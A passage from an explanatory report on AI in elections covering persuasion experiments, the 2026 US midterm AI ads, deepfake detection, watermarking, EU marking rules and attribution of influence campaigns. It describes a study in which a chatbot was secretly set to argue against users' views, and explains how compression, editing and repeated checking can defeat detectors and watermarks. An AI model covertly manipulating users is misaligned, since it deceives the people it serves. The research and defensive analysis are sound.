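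The study also did not measure how many people read the site. Most of the site's articles were probably background material, meant to make it look real when it published an invented story. One invented story, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media posts and reached members of Congress. Publishing 2.4 times as much background material may not have deceived proportionally more people.

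### What persuasion experiments found

AI could already write effective propaganda in 2021. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write others on the same topics. They asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

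| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best of three GPT-3 articles from an improved prompt | 52.7% |

The last row overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best of three articles on each topic after seeing how readers had responded, so the result partly reflects chance. Participants also answered immediately after reading, on subjects that many had probably never considered.

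Later experiments mostly tested conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers collected 76,977 responses. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

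Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Giving the models information about the person added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages over a generic one. Their messages were about controversial American issues, on which people may have firmer opinions, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the subject.

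People also seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In a *Nature* study, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the chatbots moved Americans by "a couple of percentage points". PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a shift of nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The higher figure may describe people who initially opposed the candidate, since chatbots moved them more. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

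On a scale where 0 means certain support for Donald Trump and 100 means certain support for Kamala Harris, a shift of four points doesn't mean that 4% of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

By 2026, AI was beating people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders discuss British policy with strangers by text. AI moved opinion by about 13 points on the same kind of 100-point scale, further than any group of humans:

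| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI won largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The result is therefore less alarming for doorstep campaigning than for text chats, because speech limits how quickly anyone can deliver an argument.

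In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, so its advantage extended to decisions about real money, though the amounts were small.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign using such conversations would therefore do best to hold them shortly before the vote. It would also gain little by telling the truth, because participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

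### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In those conversational experiments, researchers ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. The study's 3,160 participants, all registered voters in California, Florida or South Dakota, first spent four weeks using an assistant similar to ChatGPT that the researchers had built.

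For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers then asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion had shifted support for it by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9. A more sensitive measure based on three questions barely detected a covert effect, which was about a tenth the size of the open one.

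The 21-point figure is a change in the share of people who supported the payment, so it isn't comparable with the 13 points in the debating experiment. On the three-question measure, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, which is close to the debating result.

Covert persuasion did poorly partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of treated users had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for discussion, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

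The mentions were also brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. More mentions didn't seem to increase persuasion. Users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Timing probably widened the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert mentions were days or weeks old. If the 21 points faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did in the *Science* study, about eight would remain after a month, which is still far more than 1.

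A hidden slant can sometimes have a larger effect. In an earlier part of the experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly set to favour social media in some of the conversations. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income and 0.36 for the open conversation. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. A biased chatbot may therefore influence people most when they ask it about the subject themselves.

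In an election, those people are voters who ask about candidates. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. But even a small share of conversations can involve many people. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports a survey in which about two in five voters had already received election information from an AI search summary.

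### Why this doesn't transfer directly to a hostile campaign

Velez and colleagues tested what a company could do with its own chatbot. A foreign intelligence service usually lacks that control and must work through fake accounts, advertisements or pages that it hopes a chatbot will find. Unlike researchers, who can pay people to participate, it must first attract people's attention.

Participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part and are usually paid, and in the 2026 debating study they typically stayed for 14 minutes. Voters can ignore a political message from a stranger on X, and those who reply may be unusually interested in politics and hard to persuade. Participants also hear only one side before answering the researchers' questions, while voters may hear the other side's reply the same evening.

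The experiments could underestimate the effect of a hostile campaign in other ways. Participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, but a covert operator would not warn people. The operator could also build trust over weeks, as romance scammers do, and lie whenever that helped.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the subject:

votes changed = voters who have a conversation × share persuaded × share of those still persuaded on election day

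In the earlier example of an election with five million voters and a winning margin of 10,000, 5,001 people switching sides would change the result. Suppose a hostile operation gets 100,000 voters into a proper conversation and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The operation would change 8,400 votes if it initially won over 21 in every 100 of those voters, as with basic income, and 800 if it won over two in every 100.

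The same operation could therefore decide a close referendum on a subject few voters had thought about, yet fail in a race between two well-known politicians. Current AI could easily hold 100,000 conversations, but it would be much harder to find that many voters willing to talk to an account they don't know.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 US elections, some candidates used AI openly. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, running for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi after she refused to debate him. In New York, former governor Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted a deepfake advertisement attacking his opponent and soon deleted it. Both men lost, but their defeats are weak evidence about AI's effect because they might have lost by more or less without it.

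The foreign operations of 2025 were mostly covert. The EEAS found that Russia targeted elections in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. Moldova, where operators used AI videos to impersonate real people, had 94 incidents that year, behind only Ukraine with 112 and France with 107. These figures cover all kinds of manipulation, with or without AI, and they count attempts, so they don't measure how many Moldovans changed their minds.

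The best figures for the US midterms of November 2026 are on domestic advertising. In early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. By October the project had found 220, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that total and said Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

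These totals measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, so they are a better measure of reach than of production. Campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on conventional ads if AI hadn't existed. The totals also cover any ad made or enhanced with AI, whether it contains a harmless synthetic background or a fabricated speech. The project considers its October total almost certainly too low because AI use is hard to detect.

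Some of the ads were clearly deceptive in form. The Express Tribune reports that the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". A viewer may recognise either ad as satire and still think less of the candidate, so counting the people who were fooled would not measure the whole effect.

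Viewers often weren't told that a political ad used AI. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame this on a patchwork of state laws. There was no federal rule on AI in political ads.

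Foreign operations also targeted the midterms, but there is much less evidence of how many people they reached. Examples include the Talarico video, the celebrity deepfakes that told Americans not to vote, and the Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented news stories. Ahmed notes that the Iranians approached outlets around the world, so some of those stories may not have been aimed at American voters. Nobody has published a total audience for the foreign material to compare with the advertising figures. American campaigns, which could legally buy airtime, probably showed AI-made political content to far more people than foreign operators did.

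A secure vote count doesn't show whether disinformation influenced voters. The Brennan Center says that China and Russia aimed disinformation at congressional races in 2024, but that there is no evidence of foreign governments successfully interfering with voting machines or vote counting in past US elections.

### Why no study has isolated an effect on a result

By early December 2026, no published study had shown that AI-generated misinformation changed an election result or measured how many votes it moved. Ten days before the midterms, Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) described the ads' electoral impact as "yet to be seen", and it was still unknown a month after the vote.

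The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. People who saw the video about Talarico were probably more likely to follow political accounts critical of him, so they would have voted differently from other Texans even without it. Campaigns also spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would mix up the effect of the ads with the reasons for buying them.

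Even a perfect comparison would need a very large sample to detect an effect that could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues analyzed data from 2,566 people and could measure the effect on support for basic income to within about 2.7 percentage points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, so a similar experiment would need about 73,000 people to get within half a point and 1.8 million to get within a tenth. In the example with five million voters, a tenth of a point is 5,000 votes, almost exactly the number needed to change the result.

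A campaign could measure the effect of using AI in its ads by making two versions of the same ad, one with AI and one with actors, and randomly assigning each television market to one version. This would separate the effect of AI from the effect of the message, though with a few dozen markets the experiment would detect only large differences.

Researchers can't ethically run that experiment with a foreign smear, because they would have to spread it to real voters. They would instead have to look for accidents, such as a platform removing a video before it reached some users, and compare people who saw it with people who were equally likely to see it but didn't. This requires records of who saw what, and the EEAS reports that most large platforms restrict access to the data needed to judge the scale of manipulation.

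## Whether people and tools can detect synthetic content

Measuring how many people saw a fake, or stopping it before it does harm, usually requires recognising it. In most tests, people recognise fakes only slightly better than chance. Automatic detectors do very well on researchers' test collections of fakes but much worse on what circulates online.

### What people see and hear

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people detected deepfakes at about the rate expected by chance. The fakes in those papers date from 2024 or earlier. Generators have improved a lot since, so there is little reason to think unaided viewers now do better.

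Newer results for faces are only slightly more encouraging. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's performance, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the faces are fake. Stockner and colleagues advise caution about whether this result matters in practice.

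Findings for video vary more. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites some studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at judging whether videos of someone talking were real. It also cites a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, probably helped by knowing how famous politicians look and talk.

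Barrington and her co-authors cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall of 2024. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some of the voices were AI-generated.

| What the listener heard | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
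|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Even when listening for AI, they mistook about four in ten clones for real voices and about a third of real voices for clones.

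The machinery maker's clerk was more like the listeners in the first group, who had no reason to think about AI. But the clerk had heard the director before, while the experiment used strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone good enough to fool strangers may not convince a partner or close friend. But people are less reliable at recognizing voices they know only slightly, and many employees don't know their managing director's voice well.

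Training may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), researchers briefly trained listeners with real and AI-generated voices. Afterwards, the listeners' brains responded differently to the two, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart. The researchers hope more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains pick up. Until a study shows that it can, companies shouldn't rely on staff to recognise cloned voices.

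### How detectors work and what defeats them

Developers train a detector on examples labelled real or fake, and it learns which patterns go with each label. For text, the patterns are habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". These habits change from one model to the next, a careful writer can edit them out, and a short email contains few of them.

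Audio detectors analyse the sound wave or how its energy spreads across frequencies over time. Most video detectors focus on faces. They check single frames for signs that a face was generated or pasted in, and sequences of frames for changes that a real face wouldn't make.

Many of these traces are too fine to see, and ordinary processing can erase them. Platforms usually compress uploaded videos, which discards detail that viewers won't miss. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) explains that heavy compression in the common H.264 format destroys the detail that many detectors use.

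*SynthForensics* (2026) tested how heavy compression affects 15 detectors on AI-generated videos of people. It measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. Heavy compression cut the average AUC from 68% to 45% on one set of videos, from 63% to just over 50% on another, and from 69% to 61% on a third. It also reversed the ranking of the detectors, because those that had performed best relied on the finest traces of AI generation.

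Detectors also struggle with new kinds of generator. A detector trained on face swaps learns to recognise the traces that face-swapping software leaves, but a model that creates a whole video from a written prompt leaves different ones. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that two video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from such models. Retraining the detectors on recent examples narrowed the gap to about 5%. Detectors can therefore catch up with new generators, but only if someone keeps collecting new fakes and labelling them correctly.

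Simple edits also reduce detectors' accuracy. In the same study, background music lowered it by 18% for audio detectors, and text across an image lowered it by 9% for image detectors. Videos that mixed real and fake faces were even harder to classify, because most video detectors are designed on the assumption that a video is either entirely real or entirely fake. None of these edits requires any skill, and people often add music or captions for innocent reasons.

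### Results on real-world material

Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024. The material covered 52 languages, and most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The researchers tested three freely available detectors for each type of media, then 22 commercial models.

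| Type of media | Free detectors: average AUC on older tests | Free detectors: average AUC on the 2024 material | Best commercial model: accuracy on the 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

Researchers often quote the result as a fall of about half, with drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure doesn't match the paper's own table, which implies a fall of about 41%. More importantly, "half" understates the decline. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, so the audio detectors' fall from 1.00 to 0.51 means they lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake.

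The commercial models did much better, but the best image model still missed 29% of the fakes. When it flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time. A newsroom could reasonably act on those flags but shouldn't assume that an unflagged image is real.

People mostly submitted items that they couldn't judge themselves, so the test probably contained few obvious fakes and was harder than everyday use. However, the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which audio clips were fake, which inflated those detectors' audio score. They also estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy, but they base this on how often their own labellers agreed, and labellers can agree and still be wrong. The labellers also searched for original sources and read fact-checks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone can detect from the file alone.

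The commercial models date from December 2024, and both generators and detectors have changed since then. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully tuned one of the free image detectors that had done badly. Its accuracy on the 2024 images rose from 63% to 81%, almost matching the best commercial model. Part of the original failure therefore came from poor tuning, which can be fixed.

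In newer tests, detectors still do worse on real-world fakes than on laboratory ones. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), one recent detector has an AUC of around 99% on two standard collections but about 80% on fakes from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a set of AI images that had fooled people, on which the performance of leading detectors fell towards chance. *VendorBench-100* (2026) calls the evidence on whether laboratory accuracy carries over to real data "consistently discouraging".

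### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a company screens 100,000 phone calls, of which 1 in 1,000 is synthetic, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and genuine calls:

synthetic calls flagged = 100 × 95% = 95

genuine calls flagged = 99,900 × 5% = 4,995

share of alarms that are true = 95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

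The staff would investigate about 53 genuine calls for every synthetic one and would soon stop paying attention. In the next table, the detector's accuracy stays the same and only the share of synthetic calls among those it checks changes.

| Synthetic calls among those checked | Alarms that are true | Unflagged calls that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
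| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

A detector is therefore much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. The clerk's caller wanted €400,000 by five o'clock and asked for secrecy. If one in ten such calls is synthetic, an alarm is probably right. But if the detector raises no alarm, there is still a 0.6% chance that the call is fake, which makes the expected loss €2,400. Avoiding that loss is worth the two minutes it takes to ring the director back.

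The assumed 95% is also generous. Figures from Chandra and colleagues imply that the best commercial audio model caught 84% of fakes and wrongly flagged roughly 7% of genuine recordings. At those rates, only about 1% of the alarms in the company's 100,000 calls would be correct. Most detectors also analyse recordings after the call, and Barrington and colleagues say that checking a call in progress remains a significant technical challenge.

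### Watermarks and signed records

AI companies can mark content when their systems generate it, so that detection doesn't have to rely on accidental traces. One method is a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which changes the content in ways people don't notice. Another is a signed provenance record attached to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

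Text watermarks use the choices a language model makes between possible next words. After "the minister's speech was long and", the next word could be "dull" or "tedious", and a random number normally determines which one the model uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number instead. The sentence reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match it more often than chance would explain.

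As a simplified example, suppose a text contains 20 choices between two equally good words. Someone writing without the key would match it about half the time, so the chance of matching all 20 by luck is about one in a million. If an editor then picks again at random for half of those choices, about 15 of the 20 will still match, which happens by luck in about one text in 50. With 200 choices, the same proportion of editing would leave about 150 matches, far too many to be explained by luck. Longer texts therefore survive editing better, although a complete rewrite removes the watermark from any text.

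Factual passages offer fewer choices of wording, so they carry a weaker watermark. A match also shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID for its Claude models, explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. If a Ukrainian witness wrote a truthful statement and an aid worker translated it with Claude, the English version would test positive.

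Image and audio watermarks are embedded in the pixels or the sound. OpenAI puts SynthID in supported images and audio, and warns that compression, cropping or added noise can weaken it. A watermark usually carries little information, perhaps just a reference number.

A C2PA record can include which tool made a file, when, and what edits followed. The tool or its maker signs the record cryptographically, and any later tampering invalidates the signature. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid record doesn't prove that the content is true. It shows who vouches for the file's history, and the viewer still has to decide whether to trust them, since a propaganda site could correctly sign its own videos.

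| Mark | What a positive result supports | How the mark gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | One company's model probably chose some of the words | Paraphrasing, translation, very short text |
| Image or audio watermark | A participating company's tool generated or exported the file | Heavy compression, cropping, noise |
| C2PA record | The named signer vouches for this history, and nobody has altered the signed record | Screenshots, re-saving, conversion, some uploads |

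C2PA records and watermarks work better together. If a platform strips the C2PA record from an image, a watermark can contain the reference number needed to find a stored copy. Young and colleagues consider this combination one of the few ways to validate a file's origin with high confidence. They don't have that confidence in files from ordinary cameras that work offline, because someone who controls the camera may be able to tamper with what it signs. Such cameras would need secure hardware.

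A missing mark doesn't show whether a file is genuine or AI-generated. The file could be a real photograph, an AI image that lost its mark in a screenshot, or the output of a system that never added one. OpenAI's checking tool detects only OpenAI's own signals, so a clean result doesn't rule out another company's model. A criminal can also run a freely available model on a private computer and switch off any marking it applies.

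An attacker with unlimited access to a public watermark detector can alter a fake slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks in one file, before opening their detectors to everyone. But a watermark that only its maker can read is of little help to journalists who need to check a video quickly.

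### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking content. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the technical marking duty covers text, images, audio and video. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

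The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the law also applies to companies that don't sign. By 18 November the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google announced in July that it was signing too. ElevenLabs was not on the November list, although *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names it as one of Google's partners on AI transparency tools.

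Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the code's technical requirements. Providers generally need at least two layers of marking, such as a signed record and a watermark. They must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle for free. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool.

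The code accepts a watermark alone for ordinary text, which can't carry an attached record, and exempts texts under 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts at roughly 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. That makes the exemption sensible, but a fraudulent email asking a clerk to change a supplier's bank details easily fits within 150 words.

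Companies are still putting the rules into practice. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for its current models and many older ones. So far, only selected organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, can use the watermark detector. OpenAI's help page covers marks for images and audio and describes marking text as a goal.

Labelling rules will work best on people who don't intend to deceive. An advertising agency will label its synthetic chief executive, and a careless user who shares an AI image will often leave the image's mark in place. The criminal who rang the clerk would ignore the labelling duty because they had already committed a more serious offence. Viewers who get used to labels may also take unlabelled content for real.

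### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made, may grow as people learn how hard fakes are to detect. For example, if a real recording captured the energy minister admitting that power cuts were coming, the minister could claim it was a voice clone, and many listeners would have no way to check.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the report was in writing, and it worked better than apologising or saying nothing. It was largely ineffective against video.

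That last result may be less reassuring now, because the experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. People may now more readily believe that a damaging video is fake, so video could offer less protection than it did then. The participants were also reacting to a denial in a survey, whereas in a real scandal journalists and opponents would challenge the denial and the politician's allies would repeat it.

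Detection errors make it easier for liars to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In the voice experiment, listeners asked whether each clip was real mistook a third of the genuine voices for AI. A politician could also submit a genuine recording to ten detectors and publicise only a result that flags it as AI. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real detectors probably share some weaknesses, which would lower this figure, but publishing only the favourable result would still mislead people.

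Attackers can abuse marks in a similar way. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, an opponent could use an AI tool to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph, then circulate the new version with its AI mark. A viewer who saw only the label "AI-modified" might dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing people which part of an image was edited, so they can see that the change was trivial.

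Signed records can also reduce the liar's dividend. If a broadcaster signs its footage at the time of recording and preserves the record, the minister would have to accuse the broadcaster of forgery instead of vaguely blaming AI. Signing helps least with recordings by ordinary witnesses, whose phones may not sign anything and whose videos often pass through several apps before a journalist sees them.

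### Checks that don't require detection

The clerk could have checked whether the managing director wanted the payment by hanging up and ringing the director on a number from the company's own directory, without needing to know whether the voice was synthetic. This check works equally well against a cloned voice, a human mimic and a forged email, and better cloning software doesn't weaken it.

A call to verify a payment request may reach the criminal if the number came from the caller or the suspicious email. A criminal who has taken over the director's phone would answer even a call to the correct number, so large payments should also need a second person's approval. Fraudsters often impersonate bosses, so the requirement to call has to cover requests that appear to come from a boss. A clerk who fears a reprimand for delaying an urgent deal may skip the call.

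Calling back takes little time if the firm limits it to risky requests. If the machinery maker receives 200 requests a year for large payments or changed bank details, and each check takes three minutes, the checks take ten hours a year. In the earlier example, voice cloning raised the firm's expected losses from fraudulent calls to €80,000 a year. If calling back stopped 90% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed, it would save €72,000 a year.

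Known cases suggest that checking who is making a request can expose fraud, though they can't show how often it works. The Arup employee in Hong Kong discovered the fraud by checking with head office, but had already made 15 transfers. At Ferrari, an executive exposed an impostor by asking the caller about a book recommendation. Asking a private question is quicker than making a second call but less reliable, because the answer may be on social media or in a stolen email, and the real director may have forgotten it.

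Journalists and fact-checkers can use the same approach with public material. The labellers for Deepfake-Eval-2024 first searched for the original source of each item, then looked for visible signs of AI when they needed more evidence. In the Talarico case, the strongest evidence came from a reporter who contacted the former pupil whose name was on the accusation.

Contacting the person in a recording is less useful when that person has a reason to lie. If the minister really admitted that power cuts were coming, the minister's office will deny it when a reporter calls. The reporter would then need evidence that the minister doesn't control, such as the original file, accounts from others in the room, or the grid operator's plans.

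## Whether campaigns can be traced to those behind them

Attribution means establishing who is behind a campaign, and with what confidence. Even if the energy minister proves that the video announcing power cuts is fake, the government still doesn't know who made it. Attribution involves four separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the next.

| Question | What might answer it in the minister's case | What would still be unknown |
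|---|---|---|
| Is the content synthetic? | A detector, or proof that the minister was elsewhere | Which tool made it |
| Which model made it? | A watermark from one company's voice generator | Who was using the generator |
| Which accounts belong together? | Sixty accounts that opened in the same week and repost within seconds | Who controls or rents them |
| Who directs them? | A contract, a payment or written instructions | Whether that client was acting for someone else |

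Evidence about which AI model a campaign used can seem to point to a different country than evidence about who ran it. The EEAS describes about twelve seemingly independent news websites, known as Falsos Amigos, whose operators used DALL-E, an image generator from the American company OpenAI. The operators had left their prompts in the file names of several site icons, which identified the model. An ordinary registration record showed that the sites' central web domain belonged to a company set up by two Chinese state broadcasters.

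Uncertainty also builds up from one question to the next. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that the sixty accounts belong together. If they do, the investigator is 80% sure that a certain marketing firm runs them, and if it does, 60% sure that a foreign government hired the firm:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 43%

Each step looks more likely than not, but the whole explanation is more likely wrong than right.

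### The evidence, and what AI does to it

Much of the evidence that links websites and accounts concerns how they are set up rather than what they publish. Two sites may run on the same server, or one person may have registered both domains. An identifier that belongs to a single customer's account is much stronger evidence than a shared hosting company, which may have thousands of unrelated customers.

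Timing can also link accounts. If sixty accounts repost a video within five seconds of each other, one program probably controls them. But newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical stories within minutes, so analysts need other evidence too.

Payment records are especially useful for finding out who directs a campaign, because somebody usually has to pay the people running it. Banks and payment companies hold these records, and outside researchers rarely see them. The EEAS wants its analysts to work more closely with police and financial investigators, partly to strengthen attribution.

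AI weakens linguistic evidence of a campaign's origin more than other kinds of evidence. The Russian operators behind the sham International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. OpenAI found linguistic slips only in material that the operators hadn't made with ChatGPT. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the word for traffic light unchanged. Several Slavic languages use that word, so it didn't identify the country. OpenAI had better evidence from the ChatGPT accounts, whose users wrote prompts in Russian.

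Copied wording is also becoming less useful for tracing campaigns, because a model can rewrite one story for each of 70 websites, and a search for identical sentences would then miss the connection. However, an operator who gives the model the same instructions every time may produce texts with a new shared pattern. The EEAS found AI-written texts in different languages that followed near-identical templates. A careful operator could avoid this by varying the instructions.

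The skill an attack required used to be another clue to who was behind it, since only a well-funded group could run some kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that skill is no longer a reliable clue in hacking operations, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a team.

AI does much less to hide who owns a domain, rents a server or pays the staff. Operators can conceal these things with false names and intermediaries, as they could before AI. They can partly disguise posting times, because software can easily spread posts over several hours, but a campaign about breaking news can't wait long.

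Attackers also increasingly use the same tools. In its 2026 Threat Landscape, ENISA judges that criminals, hacktivists and state-linked hackers rely on similar tools, methods and ways into systems, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. ENISA is describing cyberattacks, but the same problem arises when influence operations hire the same suppliers.

### Grouping activity before naming anyone

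The EEAS and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, use information manipulation sets to group accounts and incidents before they know who is behind them.

In the Matryoshka set, one group of fake accounts on X and Bluesky posts impersonation videos and a second group reposts them. If a new video spreads through the same two groups, analysts can add it to the set without knowing who made it. The EEAS calls Matryoshka Russia-aligned but doesn't attribute it to anyone.

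One actor can run several campaigns. The Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU sanctions, operates both Doppelgänger, which imitates the websites of news outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, and a separate set of invented media brands.

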